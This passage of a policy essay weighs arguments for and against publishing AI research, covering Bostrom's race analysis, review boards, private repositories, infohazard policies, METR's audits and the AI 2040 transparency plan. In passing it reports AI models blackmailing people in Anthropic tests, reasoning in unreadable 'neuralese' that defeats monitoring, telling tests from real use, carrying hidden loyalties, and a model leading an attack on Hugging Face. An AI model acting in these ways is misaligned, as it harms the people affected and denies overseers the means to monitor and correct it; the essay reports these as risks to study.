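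Now suppose safety researchers also stop publishing, as Leake wants. They waste time on problems others have already solved, so each step takes two and a half years instead of two. Safety research now takes twelve and a half years, and AGI again arrives before it is finished, unless withholding the safety papers delays AGI by at least another year and a half. Leake replies that solving the problem without open communication would be harder but not impossible. She would accept slower safety research if capabilities research slowed more.

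Sequential work also makes private communication more important, because whoever takes the third step needs to know how the second turned out. MIRI could share results within one building, and Soares believed that breakthroughs of this kind regularly come from small communities. Leake's advice to keep ideas to oneself is harder to reconcile with sequential work, because five isolated researchers who each have to take all five steps would make little more progress than one.

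Capabilities research may be just as sequential as safety research, since developers learn from one generation of models how to build the next. Early safety work may also be worth little. Among the objections to slowing AI, Grace lists the view that safety work is best done just before developers build the dangerous systems, or is nearly useless long before then. If that is right, extra years now would do little good. MIRI spent several years on foundations that did not depend on existing machine learning and then largely gave them up, which fits this objection fairly well. One failed project can't settle the question, but advocates of the sequential argument have yet to show a chain of safety results in which each early step turned out to be necessary.

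### Openness and the end of the race

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, examined what would happen if developers promptly released their code, algorithms and scientific ideas. Bostrom expected mostly good effects in the short run. Many people can use the same algorithm at once, so openness spreads the best existing techniques, though he thought the gain would be small because so much was already public. He worried more about the last stage before superintelligence.

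If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be close to the leader. The leader then can't pause without being overtaken. In Bostrom's example, developers can finish the controls for an advanced AI only once the rest of the system works, and finishing them takes another six months. A developer with a three-month lead would have to let a rival overtake it while it did this work, and the rival may not bother with the controls at all. The leading American companies are already close enough together to face this problem.

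A tight race also makes it harder for developers to accept a safe but inferior system. If the safe version of an AI ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, a developer far ahead might still use the safe version while looking for a better solution, but a developer with rivals close behind probably would not. As the number of rivals grows, it becomes more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to.

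This is a strong argument for protecting a careful leader's lead, but a weaker one for delaying AGI. Bostrom expects small changes in openness to only modestly affect the speed of progress, and he considers that effect relatively unimportant.

He also disagrees with Leake about safety research. He calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Developers get clearer feedback about a system's power than about its safety, so they can more easily fool themselves about its safety. Outsiders can correct that wishful thinking, but only if they know what the developers are doing.

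Bostrom suggested that a project might start open and close later. If the critical stage was reasonably far off, papers released in 2017 would have spread everywhere by then, and so would not make the final race closer. That argument gets weaker every year. According to *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, and their median estimate was nine years until AGI. On that estimate, a paper published in late 2026 has about six years to spread, which is enough for most useful methods. For someone who expects AGI in two years, Bostrom's argument for early openness barely applies.

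Soares reached nearly the opposite conclusion about timing for MIRI's own research. He thought that if AGI was very close, new theory would have little time to influence how people built it, so withholding the theory would matter less. The two views are compatible because they concern different kinds of research. A cheaper way to train large models can help a rival within months, so publishing it is most dangerous shortly before AGI. A new theory of reasoning might take ten years to become useful, so publishing it is most dangerous early on. A blanket rule would withhold theory long after doing so had stopped mattering, or start withholding training methods earlier than necessary.

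Stein-Perlman says publishing less would clearly slow AI both now and later, whereas some other measures slow progress now but speed it up later. For example, if advocates persuade laboratories to spend less on computing power this year, the laboratories may increase their spending faster afterward. Publishing less is therefore attractive to anyone who values the last months before AGI most, but the benefit lasts only while the laboratories keep withholding research, as with the embargo that collapses. Stein-Perlman would also rather slow the riskier kinds of AI than AI in general, since he thinks most systems are much less risky, so his case for withholding research is narrower than Leake's.

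### Testing the premises

Some capabilities ideas from different groups clearly combine, since today's language models use the transformer together with many later methods from different laboratories. But many published methods don't work outside the original experiment, or duplicate one another. Researchers also have more ideas than they can test, so a rival often gains less from an idea than from good evidence that it works. Withholding a hundred papers might therefore deprive rivals of only two or three useful methods. Advocates can reply that nobody knows in advance which two or three, but that argument relies on authors being unable to judge which papers matter, rather than on every paper making a contribution.

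Advocates of publishing less usually count the effort that secrecy wastes but leave out that it may also encourage laboratories to invest more. Bostrom notes that a general rule requiring openness could slow progress, because companies would earn less from their discoveries and so spend less on research. He finds the overall effect unclear, since openness also saves researchers from duplicating each other's work. By the same reasoning, a general norm of secrecy would lead researchers to duplicate work but would also encourage investment by making each discovery more profitable to its owner.

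Careless developers can read a published paper as soon as careful ones can, but this matters most for companies that have plenty of computing power and lack only the method. For this to be a reason to withhold the method, whoever keeps it must also be more careful than the rivals who would have read about it.

The irreversibility of publishing is less disputed, because nobody can make readers forget a paper. Waiting also lets researchers learn more before they decide, and MIRI wanted to keep open the choice of sharing a result with everyone, with a few trusted groups or with nobody. But Soares acknowledged that the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on a result, and the more likely it was that somebody else would find it independently. How long waiting keeps that choice open is again an empirical question.

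Withholding research can also do irreversible harm. If a safety team releases a useful method three years late, other safety researchers can't recover those years. The irreversibility argument works well for capabilities papers, because delay is the purpose of withholding them. But delaying a safety paper is a serious loss, especially if safety research is as sequential as Leake believes, so her two arguments are in tension.

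There is little direct evidence on how well authors judge the risks of their own papers. They have a reason to underestimate harm, since publishing brings them credit and jobs. If several teams have the same result, the most optimistic team may publish it even if the others hold back. Authors can also overestimate harm. Someone who has little contact with the leading laboratories, and doesn't know what they have already tried, may think an ordinary idea is dangerously original. MIRI's default of not publishing still required judgment, because the institute had to decide which results deserved an exception.

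### Too few authors, and too much harmless work

Critics doubt that a few cautious authors can slow capabilities research much by withholding their papers. Suppose there are ten capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, all equally productive. Even if every safety researcher switched to capabilities full time, capabilities research would speed up by only about 10%. Safety papers help capabilities mostly as a side effect, so withholding them would slow capabilities research by much less than that. If withholding them also cut safety progress by half, it would do far more harm than good.

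This calculation is a strong argument against Leake's extension to safety research, but a weaker one against withholding capabilities papers. A small team at a leading laboratory can find a method that saves the whole industry money, so its headcount understates the effect it could have by not publishing. An occasional safety result can also matter far more than the average one. RLHF is the usual example, although Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Paul Christiano's view that it mattered little commercially, because training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well. Conjecture presents his view as an example of what it calls a dangerous argument, that pushing capabilities does little harm if others will soon do the same. It thinks the harm is greater than it looks, and that a merely plausible argument is not enough to justify the risk.

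Supporters also reply that every norm begins with the people who already hold it, and that if cautious researchers wait until most of the field stops publishing, nobody will start. Leake says she would withhold her ideas even if the effect were tiny, because it would still be in the right direction.

The first people to adopt a norm of publishing less will be those most worried about AGI, and many of them do safety research. So in its early years, a broad default like Leake's would suppress safety research more than capabilities research. That harm would be immediate, while the benefit depends on others joining later. MIRI's example did not obviously persuade the large companies to follow, since Google and others cut back on publishing mainly for commercial reasons. A default limited to capabilities papers avoids most of this problem.

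The other common objection is that withholding papers by default suppresses a lot of harmless work. Supporters accept this but think that publishing a dangerous paper is a much worse mistake than withholding a harmless one. Imagine 100 papers, of which 90 are harmless and would do one unit of good each if published. The other ten would do 20 units of harm each. Publishing everything would do 110 units of net harm, so withholding everything is better. But a reviewer who judges 80% of each kind correctly would publish 72 harmless papers and two harmful ones, for a net gain of 32 units. In this example, reviewing each paper is better than withholding them all, even though publishing a harmful paper is 20 times worse than withholding a harmless one.

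If each harmful paper does 100 units of harm, however, the same reviewer causes 128 units of net harm, and publishing nothing is better. The reviewer would need to be right about 92% of the time to break even. So a blanket default of not publishing isn't justified just because wrongly publishing a paper does more harm than wrongly withholding one. The harm must also be very large relative to how accurately people can judge papers, and at present supporters of the default mostly assume both figures.

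No measurement could settle whether the benefits of delay outweigh the harms. Bostrom points out that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, and that superintelligence might greatly reduce the death rate. Someone who gives priority to people alive today therefore has a strong reason to want it sooner, even at some risk. Someone who counts future generations equally will care much more about avoiding extinction than about when superintelligence arrives, and could accept a long delay for a small improvement in safety.

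## The case for deciding paper by paper

Supporters of case-by-case review think that capabilities results differ too much for one rule, and that careful people can tell many of the harmless papers from the harmful ones. A commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* makes this argument. Some papers bring AGI slightly closer and help safety a great deal, while others bring it much closer for almost no benefit. Authors who decide in advance not to assess their papers can't tell which kind they have written. The commenter finds weighing each result "super annoying and stressful" and expects never to know whether the decisions were right, but thinks this approach is "far superior to blanket policies".

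The commenter often withholds ideas that would matter a lot if true, and that developers would have to discover anyway before they could build AGI. The commenter sees the expectation that somebody else will eventually publish such an idea as a reason to wait, though people often treat it as a reason to publish now. A researcher can work on the idea privately and discuss it openly once somebody else has published it, so waiting has little downside. If somebody else publishes it soon, withholding it does less good, but the researcher also doesn't have to wait as long to discuss it.

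The essay's author replied that fear distorts these judgments. Worried people readily believe that a capabilities paper will do harm by some long and uncertain route, but dismiss benefits that are no less certain. Ambitious authors probably have the opposite bias, so both groups need something firmer than intuition.

### Weighing misuse against protection

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe offer a more systematic approach in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They are concerned with misuse, so they compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. A reviewer could apply their framework in five steps:

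1. Estimate what attackers would know without the paper. If they already have the knowledge, or would soon find it themselves, publishing gives them little.
2. Estimate how well attackers could use it. A method that needs thousands of chips is no help to a lone criminal.
3. Do the same for defenders, and estimate how many more people would start working on protection after reading the paper.
4. Ask whether any effective protection is possible.
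5. Ask how quickly and cheaply that protection could reach everyone who needs it.

With software flaws, the last two answers are usually encouraging. A company can write a patch and send it to its users within days, so disclosure often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion from computer security, and that it may not hold for AI. For instance, if a paper makes it easy to imitate anyone's voice, no patch will stop people from trusting a familiar voice on the phone.

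Sometimes researchers can give defenders a head start. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, describe scientists who discovered a new strain of a lethal nerve toxin. The scientists left its genetic sequence out of their first paper but gave it to colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. A blanket rule would have either hidden the discovery or released the sequence.

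A recent AI paper fits the framework equally well, because the attackers, the defenders and the possible protections are all fairly easy to identify. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) acknowledges that the methods used to establish the threat could also help somebody build malware. The researchers disclosed their results to the Government of Canada, arranged a review before publication and planned controls on access. They intend to release their test environment so others can test defences safely.

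General capabilities papers fit Shevlane and Dafoe's framework much less well, because the feared harm is a faster race rather than a specific misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe leave out such structural risks, which come from competitive pressure on everyone rather than one person's bad intentions. A reviewer could stretch the framework by treating careless developers as the attackers and safety researchers as the defenders, then ask how soon a careless developer would find the method and whether it has the chips and engineers to use it.

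The last two steps don't carry over, though. If cheaper training makes laboratories rush, no patch can fix that, and the closest substitute would be an agreement among developers to slow down. The roles also shift, because a careful developer may cut its own safety work to keep up with a careless one. Applied to these papers, the framework would count against publishing almost every powerful method that rivals wouldn't soon find for themselves. A reviewer's main job is therefore to estimate how long rivals would take to rediscover the method.

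### Procedures for reviewing papers

Wasil and colleagues designed their 2023 proposals with the race in mind. They recommend that each laboratory set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with at least one member from each of its technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would read each paper's abstract, skim the rest and exempt most papers at that point. They would read the others in full and advise the laboratory's leaders to publish them, withhold them, or publish them with some details removed. Each laboratory would choose whether to make the board's decisions binding. Ideally, researchers would consult the board before starting a project, because changing course is harder once a paper exists.

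Before a major release, the researchers would also fill in a questionnaire about its possible effects. Wasil and colleagues took the idea partly from safety checklists in aviation and surgery, and cite reviews that found fewer fatal complications where medical staff used them. The medical results are only weak evidence for the questionnaire, because surgical teams check off known steps, while AI researchers would have to guess how their rivals will react. Researchers might also fill it in as a formality, or to justify a decision they have already made.

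Wasil and colleagues propose an encrypted private repository for findings that a laboratory holds back. The researchers write the paper, time-stamp it, and add a short statement explaining why they haven't published it. If another team publishes a similar enough result, the stored paper is published too, and the time stamp proves when the researchers had the result. If no similar result appears within a set period, they may release their paper anyway. Robert Hooke similarly protected his claim to the law of springs by first publishing it as an anagram, "ceiiinosssttuv".

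This arrangement keeps a paper hidden only while hiding it can still slow somebody down. The gap between each time stamp and the rival publication would also show how long a withheld method took to resurface in public, which is the evidence the debate most lacks. But the authors would probably have to share citations with the team that published first, and somebody would have to decide when two papers are similar enough. Safety findings could also get stuck in the repository, so Wasil and colleagues suggest letting authors appeal for an exemption.

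Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) has stricter defaults. It covers only information that could bring AGI closer, and sorts projects into three levels. Only named individuals may know about a secret project, members of specified groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. Any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. A private project can become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

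Conjecture restricts access even among its own staff because the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is only a 21% chance that all 30 will. Wasil and colleagues do a similar calculation for people who each have a 99.5% chance of keeping one secret. They put the risk of a leak among 100 such people at 60%, but that is roughly the chance that all of them keep the secret. The risk of a leak is about 39%. Their figure of 92% for 500 people is correct.

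Conjecture's policy is much clearer about procedure than about what counts as dangerous. It gives five examples of presumed hazards, all about training neural networks faster, and leaves most other decisions to the project leader and a coordinator. So two companies could adopt the same policy and publish very different papers.

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from an organization that works with companies and academics, makes six recommendations:

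- Researchers should report what their paper contributes, what consequences it might have and how much computing power they used.
- They should discuss such consequences routinely with colleagues.
- Research leaders should review possible harms early in a project.
- Leaders should praise staff who identify harms.
- Peer reviewers should judge how seriously authors have considered the consequences.
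- A separate group of experts from several fields should decide what to do about risky papers.

The separate group of experts matters because authors will hide risks if admitting them gets a paper rejected. Peer reviewers can reward authors for disclosing risks, while the experts look for a safe way to release the work, such as removing some details or giving the code only to vetted people. But Partnership on AI was mainly concerned with misuse, accidents and social harms, and some of its advice would speed up an AI race. For example, if a paper reports how much computing power it took, rivals can learn what they need to copy the result.

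Laboratories and conferences are known to have used only some of these procedures. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asked authors for statements on social impact in 2020, replaced the statements with a checklist in 2021, and set up an ethics board for submitted papers. A DeepMind committee met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations, though the company's later approval rules also protect its commercial position. Conjecture adopted its policy in 2022, but it is unclear whether the company still applies it. Wasil and colleagues name no laboratory that had adopted their board, questionnaire or repository.

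### An invented example: a 30% saving

Suppose a laboratory finds a method that cuts the computing power needed for training by 30%. Suppose also that engineers at a rival could start using the method within a month of reading the paper, and that the paper's authors think another laboratory will probably discover it within a year.

The questionnaire from Wasil and colleagues starts with how the work might cause harm. The authors can't think of any crime it would make easier. They must also imagine that the release contributed to a catastrophe and explain how that might have happened. Wasil and colleagues suggest defining a catastrophe as an incident with 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The authors imagine a careless company training a dangerous model before its safety team is ready. Since this is at least somewhat plausible, they have to consider alternatives to full publication.

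They then consider the race, and admit that they would feel pressure to speed up if a competitor had released the method and they didn't have it. The method makes a rival's chips go about 1.43 times as far in training. A rival whose effective computing power is growing tenfold a year would otherwise need about eight weeks to gain as much, so publication could move every capable rival forward by that much. The authors add that a careless company with plenty of chips would benefit most, and that a press release would add to the hype.

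Next they list the benefits. The laboratory would gain credit and recruits, outsiders could check the result, and university groups, including those that study safety, could train larger models for the same money. Finally, the authors propose what to release, to whom and when, and explain how they would prevent leaks. The board can reasonably reach any of three decisions.

Publishing the paper now makes sense if several rivals are already close to the same method. Withholding it would delay them by only a few weeks, and university researchers, who are less likely to find the method themselves, would lose a useful tool.

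The board can store a paper in the repository for up to a year. The authors can still prove when they found the method, and the board can change its mind if it learns more. Until the paper is released, university groups have to wait, and rivals have to spend time and computing power looking for the method.

Keeping a method secret from everyone except a few safety researchers is the best choice if the method would be far more powerful in combination with other methods, or if a reckless company lacks only this method to catch up. Sharing it with those researchers keeps some of the benefit for safety research, but each new recipient makes a leak more likely.

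The repository looks best on these facts. The authors expect others to rediscover the method within a year, so they would lose fairly little by waiting that long, whereas publishing now would immediately help every rival. If they expected rediscovery within a month, publishing would be better, and if they expected it to take five years, the board would have a stronger reason to keep the method secret for longer. The decision depends mostly on how soon others will rediscover the method, which is the estimate the authors are least able to make.

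Conjecture's policy would treat the method as hazardous from the start, because its five examples of hazards include a new technique for training networks faster. They also include letting outsiders know that the company uses a published technique of this kind, so Conjecture would presumably not even announce the 30% saving.

### Reviewers with commercial motives

Reviewers who work for a laboratory have reasons to please it. The board that Wasil and colleagues propose would weigh corporate interests as well as catastrophic risks, and they acknowledge that members might fear retaliation for opposing a paper that managers are eager to publish. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the board acted for safety or commercial reasons, a problem that Partnership on AI notes too.

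Independent reviewers could help. Wasil and colleagues suggest that an outside organization might eventually run the boards. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes further, proposing that high-risk organizations and researchers submit results to verification authorities before publication. The authorities would check each paper for restricted research, perhaps using automated classifiers to save time. One precedent is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the US government block publication of patent applications that affect national security.

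An outside authority could stop a company from publishing a dangerous method to impress investors, but not from withholding an embarrassing result, because it would see only the papers the company wanted to release. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) addresses this problem by separating the evidence for a safety claim from the technology. Drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. Similarly, the laboratory in the example could keep its training method secret and still report how the resulting model did in safety tests.

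Biology offers a mixed precedent for outside review. In 2011 an American advisory board recommended that scientists remove key methods from a paper on making the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. The board reversed its recommendation after the scientists revised the paper. Its advice was not binding, and Partnership on AI says it is unclear whether the scientists would have followed the original recommendation. After that recommendation, leading researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year, which Wasil and colleagues credit with giving governments time to develop new safety standards. The pause gained time mainly because researchers stopped doing the experiments, and they could withhold a paper without stopping.

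### Harmless papers that add up

Supporters of a blanket rule point out the main weakness of judging papers one at a time, which is that methods from separate papers can combine. A reviewer might reasonably approve ten papers that each cut training costs modestly but together make training far cheaper. Partnership on AI also recognizes that a small improvement can push a technology past a tipping point, after which harmful uses become widespread.

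Shevlane and Dafoe answer this by judging whole strands of research rather than isolated papers, and asking what decision one would want across the field. Wasil and colleagues similarly ask in their questionnaire what would happen if other groups also released this kind of work. The board in the example would then be deciding how to treat training methods that save a lot of computing power, including the one in the 30% paper.

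This answer works, but it gives up some of the flexibility that made case-by-case review attractive. Once a board has decided to withhold papers that report large savings in training, it is applying a blanket rule to a narrow category, with exceptions, rather than judging each paper afresh. Partnership on AI similarly suggests risk levels for AI research, like the biosafety levels in biology. A sensible version of either policy would probably set strict defaults for a few kinds of research and decide the rest case by case, so the two sides disagree most about how many kinds the defaults should cover.

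Separate boards can also undermine each other. Suppose five laboratories independently find the 30% method, and each board has an 80% chance of withholding it. The chance that all five withhold it is only 33%, so the method will probably be published even though each board, taken alone, would probably withhold it. A single board shared by several laboratories, which Wasil and colleagues mention, would avoid this problem, but competitors would have to trust it with their secrets.

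### The time review takes

Review also takes time. Researchers rush to meet conference deadlines, peer reviewers already have too much work, and Partnership on AI warns that researchers will resent a process that can't keep up with the field. An author whose paper is delayed may lose credit to a competitor. Safety staff who review papers have less time for their own research.

Wasil and colleagues think a laboratory could manage the reviews. They suggest a deadline of around two weeks for each one, and expect a board to examine only three to ten major decisions in full at the publication rates of the time. OpenAI's research page listed 18 publications for 2022. A larger laboratory would have more to read, although most of its papers would have little to do with catastrophic risk.

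A two-week delay for capabilities papers is hardly a drawback for anyone who wants that research to spread more slowly. The delay matters more for safety papers, so a board could review them first or exempt those with no obvious capabilities use. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* similarly sets light requirements for exploratory work and much stricter ones for claims that will inform deployment or government decisions.

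Conference review often comes too late to withhold a capabilities method. Authors can post a preprint or release their code months before a conference committee reads the paper, and by then rejecting the paper would barely slow the method's spread. A board that wants to withhold a method therefore has to review it inside the laboratory or university, before anyone posts the paper or code.

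## The case for open publication and what withholding costs

Supporters of open publication distrust letting laboratories decide privately what outsiders may read. Many of them fear AGI as much as the people who want to publish less do, and some also want to delay it. They argue that secrecy makes AGI more dangerous because fewer people can notice a mistake or object to it. They also argue that there are better ways to slow the laboratories down.

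### Checking what companies claim

In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, studied the risk of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta losing control of their AI systems. All four companies took part, which gave METR far better access than most outsiders have. METR still found the work frustrating, as one of its staff explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

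METR had to justify each question in advance by showing that it was clearly relevant to the danger of a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It could ask whether any models reasoned in "neuralese", an internal form that people can't read, instead of in English. All four companies answered that they used no such designs. But METR couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they wanted. For months only a tiny group at METR could discuss all the evidence, and when the group could finally consult more people, they raised many points it hadn't considered. A friend of the staff member compared the exercise to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether they knew of any doors that might be unlocked.

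This is one participant's account, but it points to a problem with withholding methods while publishing safety results. Outsiders could judge the results, but they couldn't tell whether a hidden method had made the model's reasoning harder to read, or whether the tests had missed something that anyone familiar with the method would have looked for.

However, auditors can inspect a method without it being published. METR's staff member expects to "get really far" with audits, especially if auditors work inside the companies. METR's experience therefore supports giving auditors wide access more than it supports publishing everything. Publication also reaches people no company or government would think to consult, and they may be the ones who notice an unexpected flaw.

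### AI 2040's plan to publish almost everything

Some people who want a long delay also argue for openness. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published AI 2040, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. According to the project's announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen among the scenario's six authors. In an interview published by Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, Kokotajlo says the plan's first principle is "buy time" and its second is "total research transparency".

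The *AI 2040 transparency plan* (2026) would open nearly all frontier research to the public, including code, algorithms and documentation. The plan doesn't need secrecy to slow anyone down, because the delay comes from limits on what companies may do in large data centres. Model weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details would stay inside those data centres. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on a half-trained model, just as a company's own researchers do. To stop people from smuggling out the weights, the data centres would release only about one megabyte of data per second and keep a public copy of everything that left. At that rate, copying out a one-terabyte model would take almost twelve days, even using the whole connection.

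The main argument for open publication is that it would help officials make better decisions. Under the proposed agreement, governments would have to decide which algorithms are too dangerous to allow and how much risk a new capability is worth. Under current levels of secrecy, the only experts with up-to-date knowledge would work for the companies being regulated. Rival companies could check each other's work and would gladly report a competitor's recklessness, but they would all still have an interest in avoiding industry-wide rules. If the research were public, anyone could write a risk analysis, and courts and legislators could see whether a regulator was acting fairly.

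The main drawback is that secret projects could use the published algorithms. The authors estimate very roughly how much algorithmic progress would leak under three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Publish nearly everything | 67% |
| Keep research inside guarded sites, but let researchers come and go and auditors release redacted reports | 47% |
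| Confine researchers and auditors to the site and stop them from communicating | 14% |

The first figure is below 100% because some progress is in large datasets that would stay inside. The second is high because researchers remember what they have learned. If these guesses are right, publishing everything leaks only about 1.4 times as much as the guarded sites would, while giving the public far more to check. But the authors admit that they aren't security experts, and the figures leave out how quickly each leak happens. That speed matters for a publication slowdown, because a method that leaks after two years gives more time than one that everyone can read the same day.

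Two commenters on *AI 2040 Plan A* raise further objections. One stresses, as supporters of withholding do, that publishing is irreversible, and would prefer a policy that governments can change later. The other worries that people could use a newly published technique to make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. The plan's limits on data centres would do little about either problem if somebody found a method that runs on modest hardware.

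AI 2040's case for openness depends on governments already controlling the large data centres. Under such control, a rival that reads about a better method still can't train whatever it likes. Otherwise, publishing the method speeds up everyone who has chips. The plan gives little reason to publish capabilities research today, but it suggests that secrecy would be much less necessary if AI development were slowed by other means.

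### Safety researchers outside the laboratories

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* holds that only a small fraction of people with the expertise to study AI safety can see the latest models and evidence, and that the rest work in universities, nonprofits or companies that have fallen behind. These outside researchers have to study older or weaker systems. If the leading laboratories change how they train models without telling anyone, outside researchers may spend a year on a weakness that the newest models don't have, or miss one that they do.

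Safety researchers may need access to models more than they need papers about training methods. AI 2040 describes using a model directly as perhaps the most important form of transparency, and far more informative than reading about its behaviour. A laboratory could keep a method secret and still let safety researchers experiment on the resulting model. Withholding the paper would then do much less harm to their work, except for those who want to know why a training method produces a particular flaw.

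Laboratories also keep some safety research to themselves. Often a team would rather move on to the next result than spend time writing up a small one. A company may also fear bad publicity. When Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude tried to blackmail people, it got hostile press coverage that a company with no such tests to report would have avoided. Companies that make self-driving cars similarly keep crash data private, partly because they see their safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

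Other safety results stay private because they are useful for building stronger models. One example is scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI on tasks that people find hard to check. A method that catches more of a model's mistakes can also train the model to make fewer, so a company gains an advantage by keeping it secret. A norm against publishing capabilities research would give that company a respectable excuse for the secrecy. Its rivals would then build equally powerful models without the better supervision.

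Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often they withhold research. Some Anthropic researchers say they are generally free to publish and mostly weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. A former OpenAI policy researcher describes growing obstacles, especially for papers that identify a problem without offering a solution. These are informal remarks from a few people. Sharing results privately between laboratories, for instance through the industry's Frontier Model Forum, would let rivals learn about useful safety methods but would leave out universities.

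Full openness wouldn't necessarily bring bad results to light. AI 2040 concedes that a company that can't hide embarrassing results may avoid looking for them and do research that merely looks reassuring. A company that can first share bad news with a small group of auditors has less reason to avoid tests that might produce it. Supporters of openness therefore need a way to make companies run those tests, as well as a rule that they publish the results.

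Independent researchers also censor themselves, a habit that *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* calls "alignment withdrawal". When a company's review board rejects a paper, at least a few colleagues have read it and can argue about it. When a researcher working alone decides that an idea is too dangerous to mention, nobody can point out that it is already well known or doesn't work. This loss can't be counted, since it consists largely of papers that people never wrote.

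### Concentrated power

If the best AI systems eventually do most valuable work, whoever controls them will have enormous power. AI 2040 warns that a few companies or governments could use that power to rule everyone else. Customers can rent today's models, but in a crisis the company running them, or a government giving it orders, can change how the models behave. A developer could also secretly train a model to favour a particular leader or party. Public training records would make such a hidden loyalty much easier to find, and public algorithms would help more companies, in more countries, build competitive models of their own.

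This argument conflicts with Bostrom's worry that openness produces a tight race, in which nobody can pause to finish the safety work without falling behind. If ten companies can build the most advanced systems, no single company can dominate the world, but any of the ten can be reckless. People who most fear dictatorship will prefer ten companies, while those who most fear an uncontrolled AI may prefer one careful leader.

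AI 2040 replies that full openness would make companies less eager to race, because none could keep a better algorithm to itself. Its example is neuralese, which is model reasoning that isn't in readable English. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in English so that people can monitor them, but each company has a reason to explore neuralese in case a rival gets there first. If all research were public, a company could see whether anyone was seriously trying, and would gain little by trying itself, since its competitors would immediately share the benefit.

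One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* thinks this reply underrates the advantage of being first. A company that launches a better product a few months early can win customers and revenue even if everyone later copies the method. The reply is more convincing for research companies do mainly out of fear of each other than for research customers will pay for right away.

Publishing algorithms also doesn't make computing power more equal, and it could make the largest companies stronger. Suppose a small laboratory has a tenth of the leader's chips but methods three times as efficient, which gives it 30% of the leader's effective computing power. If it publishes its methods and the leader adopts them, that falls to 10%. Publication helps whichever company has worse methods, and this is sometimes the richest one. Google's papers, which Dean complained had helped a smaller rival, could as easily have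 helped a larger one.

### Forcing laboratories to share their models

Another 2026 proposal, internal model transparency, would slow the race by making laboratories share models instead of papers. A laboratory would have to offer each new model to researchers at rival laboratories as soon as its own staff started using it.

The proposal targets the automation of AI research. A laboratory with the best coding model can use it to build better models of every other kind. For example, if Google DeepMind led in science and Anthropic in coding, Anthropic could use its coding model to build a science model that overtook DeepMind's. If Anthropic had to share the coding model, DeepMind could combine it with better scientific data and stay ahead. Anthropic would then gain less from automating research, and each laboratory would be tempted to let the others pay for that research. Companies already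 guard this advantage. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's staff were using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

Sharing would also let rival safety teams test models that the public can't use. A research-only OpenAI model led the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and safety teams elsewhere might have noticed the danger if they could have examined the model first.

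The proposal has serious weaknesses, several of which its author acknowledges. It would probably speed up AI at first by helping laboratories that had fallen behind. A company might offer rivals a weakened version, or charge so much that nobody used it. Coding models earn a lot of money from ordinary customers, so companies would keep improving them anyway. A rule limited to American companies would let Chinese laboratories automate their research without sharing anything.

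Even so, the proposal uses a trade-off that Bostrom noticed in openness generally. Compulsory sharing helps followers but makes each discovery less profitable to its owner. The proposal would slow the field more than secrecy does if the hope of getting ahead drives laboratories on more than a lack of ideas holds them back.

### Christiano on sharing what models can do

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped start the evaluation group that became METR, made a narrower argument for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He defended publishing information about what AI systems can and can't do. He focused mainly on agents, which are programs that have a language model work through a task step by step. He wanted evaluators to publish their test tasks, their results and detailed descriptions of an agent's strengths and weaknesses.

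Nobody could build a new model just from a report that it can break into a company's network. But evaluators can't always separate information about what a model can do from information about how to build it. Christiano would also share small improvements in an agent's design when nobody could understand the test results without them.

He thinks people who underestimate AI make predictable mistakes. A laboratory won't spend enough on protecting a model from theft if it doesn't realise how much harm the model could do. It may trust a safety test because it wrongly assumes the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond to dangerous capabilities only when they know about them, and clear public evidence makes a reckless position harder to defend. He guesses that a realistic improvement in public understanding could cut the risk by "tens of percent".

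He accepts that such information can also speed up progress, by attracting investors or showing researchers what to fix, but he expects this effect to be much smaller. The people working hardest to build stronger models already know roughly what the models can do, so publishing a test mostly informs everyone else. Enthusiasts are also running short of chips and trained staff, so adding more enthusiasts speeds up progress less and less. As a "wild guess", he puts the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harms, so even if he has overestimated the benefits fivefold, they would still at least equal the harms.

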